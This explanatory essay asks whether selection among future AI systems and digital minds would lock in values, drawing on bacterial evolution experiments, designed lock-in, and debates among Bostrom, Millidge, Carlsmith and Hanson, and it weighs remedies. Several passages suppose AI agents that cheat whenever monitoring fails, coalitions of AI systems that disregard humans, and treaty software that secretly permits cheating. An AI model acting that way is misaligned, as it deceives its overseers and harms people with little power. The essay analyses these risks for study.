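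Whether the winning values stop changing also depends on how widely competitors mix. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* describes an experiment with three strains of the bacterium *E. coli*, each of which beat one of the others and lost to the other, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three survived when they competed only with their neighbours, but one took over when they mixed freely. AI systems that compete in a single world market may be more like the strains that mixed freely.

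### Sixty thousand generations of bacteria

If changing weather keeps the lizards from settling, a population in a constant environment might eventually stop adapting. The biologist Richard Lenski has been testing this since 1988 with 12 populations of *E. coli*, all from one strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each population to fresh liquid containing a little glucose, where the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations. They also freeze samples so they can later revive older bacteria and compete them against newer ones.

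According to *Microbial Experimental Evolution*, a biologist twenty years earlier might have expected the populations to reach their best possible fitness within a few thousand generations. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, checked whether they had stopped improving by generation 60,000. They compared two formulas for fitness *w* after *t* generations, relative to the original strain. One has an upper limit of about 1.70:

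*w* = 1 + 0.7007*t*/(*t* + 4431)

The other has no limit:

*w* = (0.00515*t* + 1)^0.095

| Generations | Gain predicted with a limit | Gain predicted without a limit | Actual average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 40,000 to 60,000 | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

The second row is the fairer test, because both formulas were based on data up to generation 50,000. All nine populations the researchers could measure had improved. This doesn't prove that fitness can rise forever, since a formula with a higher limit might also fit. Even the formula without a limit predicts very slow progress, with a gain of 24% between generations 60,000 and 600,000.

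Fitness here means success against a competitor. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved bacteria produce fewer cells than their ancestors when each grows alone. Competitors can therefore keep getting better at beating one another without becoming more productive.

Some things did become predictable. Many of the same genes changed in different populations, and all the populations that Lenski and colleagues tested became better at competing for each day's glucose. But the populations did not become alike. One had the lowest fitness and also improved the least, perhaps because its early mutations left few further improvements available. Another was the only one of the 12 to evolve the ability to feed on citrate, which had been in every flask from the start.

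*Coexisting ecotypes in long-term evolution emerged from interacting trade-offs* describes a population in which two types emerged and coexisted for more than 14,000 generations. Both kept evolving, and no third type replaced them. This may be unusual, since *Phenotypic and molecular evolution across 10,000 generations in laboratory budding yeast populations* questions how common stable coexistence is. But the same paper also reports that genes kept changing at a steady rate while fitness gains slowed.

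Bacteria have no values, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that a constant environment soon produces a final winner. Harris's proof that self-designing AIs converge on maximum fitness assumes that fitness has an upper limit, and even these bacteria, in a very simple environment, have not clearly reached one. They took about 25 years to go through 60,000 generations. AI systems that redesigned themselves once a week would need more than 1,100 years to go through as many, although a designer that can plan might run out of improvements much sooner than random mutation does.

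### If technology stops advancing

The best reason to expect competition to settle is that technology may eventually stop changing. Assadi argues that what is advantageous might then stop changing too, and Hanson's picture of competition in a stable universe rests on a similar assumption. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill calls this end point technological maturity, when a society has discovered essentially everything it can. He expects upheavals to become rarer before then, as fewer discoveries remain. He also argues that past turmoil doesn't show the future will be equally unsettled, since a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest.

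However, a competitor's environment consists largely of other competitors, and they can keep changing after technology stops changing. The rules of chess have hardly changed for centuries, but players still abandon openings once their opponents learn to counter them. If each set of values does well only against certain rivals, the dominant values could keep cycling, as the lizards do, even without new inventions.

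Competitors would also face new conditions. Once they had settled all the space within reach, speed would matter less and defence more. Stars would burn out. Hanson expects a civilisation from Earth to meet expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem of competition would arise again at every such meeting.

A billion years of stability would count as lock-in, but much smaller upsets could end that stability sooner. Suppose each century brings a 1% chance of a change that makes different values fit. The original winners would then have a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years and a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000. For a 50% chance of lasting a million years, the risk would have to be below 0.007% a century.

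### Values that somebody maintains

Under designed lock-in, someone works to keep that risk low. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that would very probably pursue them for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

This relies on error correction. *Weak point in most important century* describes the basic method of keeping several copies of anything important and using them to reverse unwanted changes. Suppose each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted between checks. With three copies, the chance that most of them are wrong is about three in a million. With 11, it is less than one in a trillion. But this works only if the errors are independent. Extra copies don't help if the original instructions contain a mistake or if one clever argument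 can persuade every copy.

MacAskill suggests that a government using this method could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and army, and store copies in several places. Whenever later systems learned or changed, officials could reload the original and ask it whether its successors still followed the constitution. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

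A regime would not need all this technology at the start. If it can secure power for ten years, it may use them to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Even with a 5% chance of losing power in each period, it would have about an even chance of lasting 14 periods, which add up to 164,000 years. It might fail much earlier if it could not keep doubling the time it secured.

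Selection has no comparable way of protecting particular values. If conditions change, the values that used to win start to lose. But the pressure to win doesn't depend on a single constitution or ruler, so no coup or change of heart can remove it. Particular values are probably more permanent under designed lock-in, while the pressure to win can last as long as competition does.

The two processes could also coexist. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether natural selection would act among several immortal powers with conflicting values. It would if they could take resources from one another. Each power's values might stay the same while its share of the world grew or shrank, and no new values would appear to replace those that died out.

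MacAskill's essay suggests two ways for such powers to stop competing. They could build AGIs loyal to a treaty and put them in charge of both sides' weapons, if each side could verify what the other's systems were designed to do. Alternatively, defence might be so strong that the first owners of each star system could keep it indefinitely. The values that last would then be those of whoever was powerful when settlement began, even if other values would have won a longer contest.

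### Changing values under constant pressure

Even if the winning values keep changing, most alternatives can remain shut out. Suppose three ideologies replace one another in a cycle, and each gives up less than 1% of its growth to serve other aims. A fourth gives up 10% to care for people who can no longer work, and never gains power. Revolutions would be constant in this world, but supporters of the fourth ideology would have no more hope of gaining power than under a permanent dictatorship.

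MacAskill accepts that a society can be locked into a narrow range of paths even if those paths involve continuing change, such as cycles of boom and bust. The definition he takes from Finnveden and colleagues also allows for this, because it requires only that powerful actors keep choosing from a much smaller set of values. An endless cycle among three ideologies would count as lock-in, and open-ended change might too, if every new winner had to put growth ahead of nearly everything else.

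The stronger the competitive pressure, the more this excludes. If competitors can give up a tenth of their growth and survive, many ways of life remain possible, and new ones may keep appearing. If they can't survive giving up even a thousandth, the values that succeed one another may differ only in details that don't affect growth.

Each ideology in a cycle also has a period in power, and its supporters may use that period to end the cycle. If the means of permanent enforcement arrived while one ideology was ahead, its supporters could prevent the next from ever replacing it. A different ideology might have become permanent if those means had arrived a few years earlier or later.

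## Would a world shaped by competition be a bad one?

Even if competition permanently shuts out most values, the ones that remain might be good, but in *The Future of Human Evolution* Bostrom argues against taking this for granted. On what he calls the "Panglossian view", evolution will keep producing things worth having because it has already produced consciousness, language and science. Bostrom describes two futures in which life keeps becoming more complex and intelligent while the things people care about disappear. He doesn't predict either, but thinks we have no strong reason to rule them out.

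### Bostrom's two scenarios

In the "mindless outsourcers" scenario, engineers learn to isolate parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so standards spread. An upload can then rent an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of keeping the skill itself. Later it rents a language module, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and manages its life. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out to those that outsource.

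The economy might end up consisting of modules and combinations of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares these combinations to corporations and states, which act in complicated ways but, on the usual view, feel nothing beyond what the people in them feel. Such a society could be extremely rich and still "uninhabited", because it would contain nobody who could benefit from the wealth. Bostrom does not object to machines replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally whether it runs on neurons or silicon.

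The scenario requires modules to work better in new arrangements than in whole minds. Bostrom concedes that a language module might have to fit a particular arithmetic module, and that both might have to fit the executive module. The most efficient unit could then be about as capable as a human mind. But he sees no good reason to count on this, because the human mind's design may be best only for brains, whose parts nobody can copy or connect to another brain. The scenario also requires the modules to be unconscious, which he asks readers to imagine but doesn't try to prove.

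In the other scenario, "all work and no fun", the workers may well be conscious, but humour, love, games, art, dancing and friendship no longer help anyone compete. The fittest way of life might be constant, repetitive work to improve "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Bostrom thinks this world would be far poorer than ours even if its inhabitants were conscious, because much of what makes life meaningful is pursuing things like love, art and games for their own sake.

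### Art and play as displays

These activities have already survived a good deal of competition. Our ancestors in the Pleistocene ice ages also did many apparently useless things, so modern comfort can't be the whole explanation. Bostrom considers the theory that art, jokes and parties persist because they are signals that are hard to fake. Only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails get healthy mates. Similarly, someone who throws lavish parties or writes good poetry shows potential partners and allies that they have resources or talent to spare.

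If future minds also need to prove qualities that others can't see, they might keep art for this purpose. Bostrom doubts we can rely on this. Many displays in nature attract mates, which minds that copy themselves don't need. Professional lenders already trust bank statements more than designer suits, and an auditor able to inspect a mind directly could verify its abilities using far fewer resources than a display requires. Some displays also have little value in themselves. At Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies in the American Northwest, for example, rival chiefs publicly destroyed large amounts of wealth. Competition could therefore preserve display without preserving music or humour.

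But these activities have uses besides display. Play and curiosity also help animals learn, and affection helps them find allies. If those uses continue, the future might keep more of what we value than it does in Bostrom's scenarios.

### Values that came from competition

Millidge developed this argument in his December 2025 talk. Human values evolved under harsh Malthusian competition, he says, so any model in which such competition destroys all value must be wrong somewhere. He thinks the models leave out the competitive advantage of cooperation. A few individuals who stop fighting one another and form a group can overpower everyone who is still alone.

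Many human feelings help such groups work. Friends help each other through bad times, and curiosity makes people explore. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who becomes much more powerful than the rest. Societies have developed these feelings into ideals such as justice, charity and duty, which they teach to each generation. Millidge thinks societies of AI systems might arrive at similar ideals, perhaps including a form of liberalism, because it lets those who disagree work together. He is also less hopeful than many writers about life without competitive pressure, where he expects values to drift at random, mostly towards things nobody would want.

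Cooperative values don't evolve everywhere, however. Millidge lists six conditions that favour them, and says how AI systems might differ from people in each.

| Condition | How it supports cooperative values | What could change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | Groups can restrain any one member | One system could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from trade | Both sides do better by cooperating | Systems that each want only one thing may have little to trade |
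| Memory and reputation | A cheat loses future partners | AI systems may remember far more than people do |
| Communication | Agents can reach agreements | AI systems could share thoughts directly |
| Cheating is possible, but others can police it | Honesty and fairness have a purpose | Mind-reading could prevent cheating altogether |
| Limited computing power | Simple moral rules save effort | A system could calculate exactly when to cheat |

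Some of these changes would increase cooperation but could still make human values unnecessary, as the last row shows. Suppose an honest deal earns an agent 3 and cheating earns it 5, but getting caught loses it future trade worth 20. Cheating then earns more on average if the chance of getting caught is below 10%. Suppose this chance is 2% in one deal out of 20 and 30% in the others. An agent that can tell the deals apart can expect to gain 1.6 over honesty by cheating in the low-risk one, which averages 0.08 per deal. If working out the odds reduces its earnings by more than 0.08 per deal, the agent does better to follow a rule against cheating. Once the reduction is smaller than that, agents that calculate outcompete agents that follow the rule.

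If better monitoring kept the chance of getting caught above 10% in every deal, the calculating agents would never cheat, and an outsider couldn't tell them from honest ones. But they would have no attachment to honesty, and would start cheating as soon as the monitoring failed.

AI systems might also merge rather than cooperate as separate agents. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because a pharaoh had to rely on generals who might rebel and officials who might keep the taxes. An AI system could send a copy of itself instead. Millidge compares the possible merger of many minds into a "super-mind" to the evolution of animals from single cells. He hopes that the super-mind's values would be a compromise among its members' values, since it would have to offer each of them a reason to join, but this would protect only those with something to contribute.

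### Friends, partners and the weak

Millidge points out that a system can be stronger than any one rival without being stronger than all of them together. Suppose one AI system has 30 units of power and ten others have 7 each. Any five of the ten can resist it, so it has a reason to treat them well. If it had 80 units, even all ten together couldn't stop it.

Four of the smaller systems have 28 units between them and need a fifth to resist the largest. Adding a human population with 0.1 units brings them to 28.1, and they still need a fifth system. No coalition depends on the humans, so fear of coalitions gives nobody a reason to look after them. Human history supports this worry. One commenter on the talk noted that humans have mostly cooperated with others of similar power, and that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. Millidge agreed with his critics that competition doesn't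 reliably produce goodness, and that successful cooperation among AI systems need not include people.

Another critic objected that Millidge treats cooperating and caring as nearly the same thing. People evolved to care about their friends for their own sake, but an agent that can work out when friendly behaviour is useful doesn't need to care. If it stopped helping a partner as soon as helping was no longer useful, most of us wouldn't call it a friend. A third commenter gave the example of corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world containing only corporations would still be dead. This is very close to Bostrom's uninhabited society. Millidge's argument gives good reason to expect a competitive world to be more orderly than a permanent war, but it doesn't give good reason to expect that anyone in that world would enjoy the order.

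### What pure expanders would be like

Carlsmith thinks a world of pure expanders could be very bad, but that the usual image of it as a mindless grey swarm is probably wrong. Expanders would have to build excellent spaceships, solve unfamiliar problems and perhaps fight intelligent rivals, so the winners would have advanced technology and a deep understanding of the universe. A simple self-replicating machine might spread for a while, but he expects it would eventually have to become intelligent if it faced much competition.

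How many other good things such a world contained would depend on how closely they are connected to competence. Carlsmith thinks consciousness has a reasonable chance of surviving. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious to some degree, expanders would be conscious too. He is less confident that they would feel pleasure, although they would still have preferences they could satisfy. Some people hope that beauty comes with good design, as it seems to in a gazelle, but he doesn't find missiles or factories especially beautiful. Cooperation would probably survive where it was useful, but with little kindness to the weak. The world might at least be varied, with many strategies coexisting as species do in an ecosystem.

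A loose connection between joy and competence might not last. Suppose productivity and joy both follow bell curves among existing minds, with a correlation of 0.3. Minds four standard deviations above average in productivity would then be, on average, 1.2 standard deviations above average in joy, so selecting the most productive would make the population happier. But designers can create minds that combine traits in new ways. If joy raises a worker's output by 5% and a joyless form of motivation raises it by 6%, competition favours the joyless form.

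Knowing what is good might not help either. Carlsmith argues that even if moral truths exist and intelligent minds tend to discover and care about them, strong enough selection could weaken that concern wherever it is a disadvantage. He compares this to an imaginary branch of mathematics in which mistakes bring power. Selection generally favours minds that are good at mathematics, but it would favour minds that make mistakes in this branch.

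Carlsmith suggests that we might feel about a world of expanders roughly as we feel about wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He thinks the chance of a really bad outcome is high enough that we shouldn't leave competition unchecked.

### Those who welcome the outcome

Hanson is more positive, at least about the early stages. He was answering Scott Alexander, who had imagined a spectrum from present-day humans to an economy he associates with the philosopher Nick Land, in which machines have replaced people as workers, investors and consumers. Alexander expected emulated workers to end up near the machine end, with drugs and mental adjustments removing any thought unrelated to the task. He doubted that calling them conscious would even mean much.

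In *Alexander on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson replies that this underestimates how useful ordinary human habits are. Breaks make workers more productive, apparently regardless of motivation. A wandering mind may notice a problem or an opportunity that a focused one misses. Workers who attend only to the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, which love and sex can help them do. Since these traits evolved because they were useful, Hanson expects designers to adapt most of them rather than start from scratch. He adds that many of the people we most admire, including Alexander, are workaholics, so it seems odd to deny that hard-working ems could have valuable lives.

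This is a good reply to "all work and no fun", but it depends on the workers being conscious. Caplan also complained on Econlib that Hanson quietly assumes ems are "just as human as you or me", and that he therefore writes very little about how biological humans would live. If Caplan's doubts are justified, even an em economy that looks cheerful could contain no conscious beings. Hanson himself offers no "long term assurances" and thinks it reasonable to worry about what we would lose. His evidence about useful habits comes from human brains, so it is weak evidence about a later period when designers no longer have to start from them.

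Others welcome the process more completely. The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin saw evolution as moving towards an "Omega point" at which complexity, consciousness and love would come together. In Carlsmith's telling, he dismissed the danger of an asteroid because he thought God clearly wanted us to get there. Land is similarly enthusiastic, though love plays no part in his vision. He regards capitalism as an inhuman intelligence that is already active and beyond human control, and wants to accelerate it even at the expense of ordinary moral concerns. He thinks intelligence that grows for its own sake needs no further justification, so it is no objection that human pleasures would disappear.

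A person can consistently hold this view if they value intelligence above everything else. But an outcome isn't good just because it won. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) accuses accelerationism, the movement associated with Land, of turning inevitability into a justification. Bostrom's earlier counterexample is a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would have to call the outcome good.

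### Judging from our own case

One weakness of the most appealing argument for optimism, that competition produced us, is that we couldn't have observed a failure. Bostrom asks us to suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before becoming intelligent. Observers on the remaining planets would all look back on a long history of progress, as we do. We can therefore learn little from our past about how reliably evolution produces intelligent life.

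A similar bias affects judgements about values, because we judge the values competition gave us by those same values. Any species that evolved values would probably approve of most of them. Darwin remarked that if people were raised like hive bees, unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Even if we are right to value what evolution gave us, we don't have to want it to continue. Carlsmith imagines small fish that give rise to medium-sized fish, which could give rise to big fish that would eat the medium-sized ones. The medium-sized fish can be glad that the process produced them and still have good reason to stop it.

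Other species offer a somewhat less biased sample. Millidge notes that affection and cooperation have appeared in many other animals, which suggests that they are not an accident of human evolution. But competition has also produced wasps whose larvae eat caterpillars alive, and lions that kill one another's cubs. None of these animals can redesign their own minds or copy themselves at will, so they are a weak guide to what competition would favour among agents that can.

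## What could stop selection, and would the remedy be worse?

Assadi considers three safeguards against competition that might lead somewhere bad: a world government could end it, strong coordination among several powers could regulate it, and a defensive advantage large enough for each community to ignore its rivals could shelter people from it. Any one of these could be enough, but none guarantees success. A world government, for instance, might decline to interfere.

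### World government

A world government could forbid practices that help whoever adopts them but have long-run effects nobody wants. In the Hear This Idea interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi applies this to space. A government could assign property rights in space and tax the owners, so colonists would gain nothing by sacrificing everything else to arrive first. It would also have to police space, and he doesn't claim to know how.

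No state has ever ruled the whole world, although the largest political units have grown from bands of foragers to superpowers. States might gradually hand over power to global bodies, but these currently have few means of enforcing their decisions. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that it believes is building weapons. The other route to world government is conquest. Assadi notes that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%, and that a similar jump could take the United States or China from about 15% to 95%. Even a share that large might not be enough to conquer a country with nuclear weapons, which help North Korea hold out against a neighbour with 20 times its output.

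The government would then have to last. If it broke up after a million years, competition could still shape most of the time that remains before the Earth becomes uninhabitable. AGI enforcers could make the government more durable, but this would be true of a bad government as well. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, warns that the subjects of a global totalitarian state would have no freer country to compare it with, and that the state could stagnate without falling behind any rival. *What is lock-in?* cites Jess Riedel's definition, under which the values of an AGI singleton are locked in if they never change. A world government that relied on such a singleton would replace selection-driven lock-in with designed lock-in.

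### Agreements between rivals

Rivals can sometimes restrain themselves without a government above them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the fishing grounds into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each fisher moved along one spot a day, and anyone who took another's spot would meet the fisher whose turn it was. Assadi takes this example from the economist Elinor Ostrom. Countries similarly agreed to limit CFCs, the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

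Agreements about military power are harder to make. A country often can't prove its strength without weakening itself. For example, showing that its nuclear forces would survive an attack might mean revealing where they are. It also can't guarantee that it will keep an agreement later. If two countries agree that one has a 60% chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 instead of fighting. But the favoured country's share could make it stronger, and it could then try to take the rest.

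New technology might help with both problems. Cryptography could let a country prove one fact about its arsenal without revealing anything else. The parties could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated, or jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement on both sides. Each side would then have to trust software that its rival had helped to write. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants were asked to write software for checking dismantled nuclear weapons. The software had to look honest to expert readers but secretly allow cheating. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real weapon, so a country could have taken credit for destroying weapons it had kept.

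Some writers expect AGIs to solve this by showing one another their code. Assadi is not convinced, because AGIs that resemble today's neural networks might understand their own workings no better than we understand our brains.

Greater wealth could also make agreement easier if extra wealth loses its appeal as agents get richer. Someone with a billion dollars, for example, has little reason to risk death for another billion. But in Blume and Easley's market models, a growing economy favours traders who are harder to satisfy, so prolonged competition could produce agents who find fighting more tempting than people do.

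### Defences strong enough to ignore rivals

Assadi thinks space might eventually protect communities from competition. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, the hunter-gatherers there could keep their way of life because they faced no competition from farmers. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will carry groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach. Until defence became that easy, communities would have to compete as hard as everyone else and put off living as they wished, as in Shulman's and Christiano's plans for spending later.

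This safeguard needs no central power, but it depends more on physics and technology than on anyone's decision. It also protects all communities equally from their neighbours, including any that torture their own members. The initial division of territory would matter a great deal, and *Beyond existential risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) includes distributions of power among the things that can become locked in.

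MacAskill and Assadi (2026) also argue in *Against Maxipok* that different value systems could divide the resources of space if defence were easy. The future could then fall somewhere between nearly perfect and nearly worthless. If so, a remedy that kept only half of those resources from pure expanders would still achieve a great deal.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Assadi uses the three safeguards to set a lower bound on the chance of an evolutionary future:

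P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures. If, for illustration, the three chances were 70%, 60% and 50%, their product would be 21%. A 10% chance that humanity first goes extinct or loses power to uncontrolled AI would lower the bound to about 19%.

Anyone who dismisses the possibility must therefore be very confident that at least one safeguard will exist, but need not be very confident in any particular one. If each of the three has an 80% chance, the bound is only 0.8%. But the second and third chances assume that the earlier safeguards have already failed, and the failures may be correlated. Countries too suspicious of one another to form a government may also be too suspicious to keep treaties.

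The calculation rests on the premise that selection decides the future whenever all three safeguards fail. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi says he can't see any other way to avoid that outcome. Shulman and Christiano give a reason to doubt the premise, since agents with other aims may be able to expand almost as fast as agents that aim only to expand. If selection had only a 70% chance of deciding the future in that case, the illustrative 21% would fall to about 15%. The bound for selection-driven lock-in is even lower, because a future that nobody chose might not be permanent.

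### Changing what evolution rewards

Bostrom thinks that if evolution is heading somewhere bad, only a singleton can redirect it. He wants to protect "eudaemonic" agents, which keep consciousness and the activities we value for their own sake. One approach would be to prevent fitter, less worthwhile agents from arising. Exact copying would stop random mutations, but minds also change as they learn, gain abilities and exchange modules, in ways nobody could fully predict. Preventing every dangerous change might require banning experiment altogether. This approach would also do nothing about growth-minded agents that already existed.

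Bostrom therefore prefers to change which traits are fit. A government could tax minds that outsource their functions to unconscious modules and use the money to subsidise eudaemonic ones. Suppose the efficient group's wealth grows by 10% a year and the eudaemonic group's by 8%. If each group owns half of the total wealth, a yearly transfer of 1% of the efficient group's wealth lets both grow by 9%. If the eudaemonic group owns only a tenth, a transfer of 0.2% is enough, and both grow by 9.8%.

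One country could do this alone, but unlike a singleton, it would have rivals, and it would fall behind one that grew by 10% a year. Its size relative to that rival would halve in 76 years if it grew by 9% a year, or in about 380 years if it grew by 9.8%. Protecting a small minority is therefore a mild handicap, but it would still be decisive over several thousand years if growth could continue that long.

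People who value eudaemonic lives might not pay for them voluntarily. Millions could want such lives to exist in the distant future, but each person's contribution would make almost no difference, so each might leave it to the others. Bostrom also worries that the efficient agents would become powerful enough to rob the rest or influence laws in their own favour.

Bostrom's idea of a singleton includes a stable alliance of leading powers, so it overlaps with Assadi's second safeguard. A singleton could leave most of life alone and intervene only when some development threatened its basic laws. To govern distant colonies, it could send only settlers who wanted to obey those laws and would make sure their descendants did too. It could also postpone settlement until it knew how to do this reliably. But Bostrom warns that creating a singleton may increase the risk of a global and permanent oppressive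 regime.

### Would regulators fix values sooner?

Preventing a thorough lock-in of values requires locking in some institutions and ideas, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill recommends free speech, more political experiments, and limits on how populous any country can become, much as antitrust law limits companies. He hopes for a "long reflection", perhaps centuries of debate about the good life before anyone settles other star systems.

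Some permanent rules leave most things open. For example, a constitution can guarantee elections without deciding who wins them. But somebody would have to enforce a limit on population even on the largest country. Hanson objects that any body strong enough to restrain nations could also impose its own values, so he expects regulation to fix values sooner than competition would. He suspects that many people favour regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose to others.

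He may well be right about the speed for biological humans, because customs spread slowly through pre-industrial warfare and population pressure. But selection among digital minds could take only a few years, perhaps less time than a government would need to agree on a response.

Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) suggests a middle course. It criticises MacAskill for overlooking institutions that are themselves selection mechanisms and preserve many values without permanent war. Religious toleration may be an example, since it removes the advantage of persecution without favouring any one faith.

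Selection would also continue under the new rules. As Hanson points out in *On Evolved Values*, it would favour whoever pleased those in power, whether a mob, an electorate or an autocrat. Bostrom's subsidy would have this problem. If officials paid for conscious minds but couldn't detect consciousness, the minds that spread would be those that seemed conscious to officials.

Hanson allows that an equilibrium might exist in which maximising reproduction also serves other values, and Bostrom hopes to create one. But Hanson thinks it would be hard to maintain and could drift. He sees only one real escape, a strong civilisation-wide government that nearly halts evolution, and he rejects it because he expects such a civilisation to rot slowly.

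### Banning only pure expanders

An audience member at Carlsmith's talk proposed a narrower remedy, permitting all values except those of pure expanders. Agents who all dislike a wasteful race can agree to avoid it, so they would need to exclude only those who want the race itself. Carlsmith thought this would help if pure expanders were the main threat, but said people would still have to consider the other ways good values can fall behind.

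Pure expanders would be hard to identify, because an altruist who is saving resources for later behaves much as an expander does, and either could lie about its plans. A ban on pure expanders would therefore require a reliable way to read minds, and whoever controlled that method could accuse political enemies of being expanders. Regulators might do better to ban conduct, such as burning a whole star system to travel slightly faster, because they could enforce that rule without knowing what anyone ultimately wanted.

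Regulators would also have to act early. If an expander's probes leave at 99% of the speed of light and pursuers leave a year later at 99.9%, the pursuers need 110 years to catch up. If they leave ten years later, they need 1,100 years. Pursuers no faster than the probes never catch up. Regulators would therefore have to monitor everyone capable of launching a probe. Carlsmith finds this kind of control frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they could not overthrow him.

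Regulation might miss milder expanders. Another member of the audience expected partial expanders to appear first, and Carlsmith replied that the same kinds of constraint would apply to them. But wherever regulators set the limit, selection favours agents just inside it. Suppose the law requires every agent to give up at least 5% of its growth for other aims. In the time a pure expander would take to double 44 times, agents that give up 20% would end up about 1% as large as those that give up 5%, starting at the same size. The law would still guarantee some room for other aims, and generous agents could cut back to 5% and postpone the rest. It would not protect aims that need more than 5% immediately.

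### Meeting a civilisation that held nothing back

Someone else at the talk asked what would happen if a civilisation that had restrained itself met one that had not. Carlsmith accepted that the restrained civilisation would lose or be drawn into an arms race. Unlike Hanson, he doubts that we will meet anyone, because life may be extremely rare.

The danger depends on the kind of restraint. A civilisation that expands slightly more slowly than a distant rival loses little space to it, so one that taxed growth lightly and kept inventing might do almost as well, provided it could defend its territory. One that had stopped technological progress would be much more vulnerable. If Hanson is right that governments without rivals decay, it might also have become worse at organising its defence.

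If some country or colony refused to join, a restrained group could meet an unrestrained one much sooner. The same worry motivates the 2026 calls for coordinated pacing of AI.

### Power and reversibility

The remedies differ in how much central power they need and in how easily people could undo them.

| Remedy | Central power needed | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| World government | Control of force everywhere | Hard to undo, especially with AGI enforcers |
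| Treaties with inspections and deposits | Inspectors and a trusted holder of the deposits | Easy to undo if they expire, hard if machines enforce them |
| Strong defensive advantage | None | Neighbours can't correct one another's mistakes |
| Taxes and subsidies under a singleton | Power to tax everyone | Rates are easy to change, but the singleton may be hard to remove |
| Ban on pure expanders | Inspection of minds or of every launch | People can repeal the ban, but can't recall probes that leave afterwards |

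Treaties that expire unless the parties renew them look like the best way to stop selection without creating something worse. Assadi also thinks that promoting coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government. But the parties that expect to win a competition have the least reason to renew a treaty, and Assadi adds that if competition really does drive history, deliberate attempts to stop it may achieve little.

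A lapse in a treaty could also have permanent effects, even if the parties soon signed a new one. This gives some reason to accept stronger central control over interstellar launches and the mass copying of digital minds, where a few years without rules could settle the outcome. The case for such control is much weaker in ordinary competition between firms or cultures, where harmful values usually spread slowly enough for people to notice and respond.
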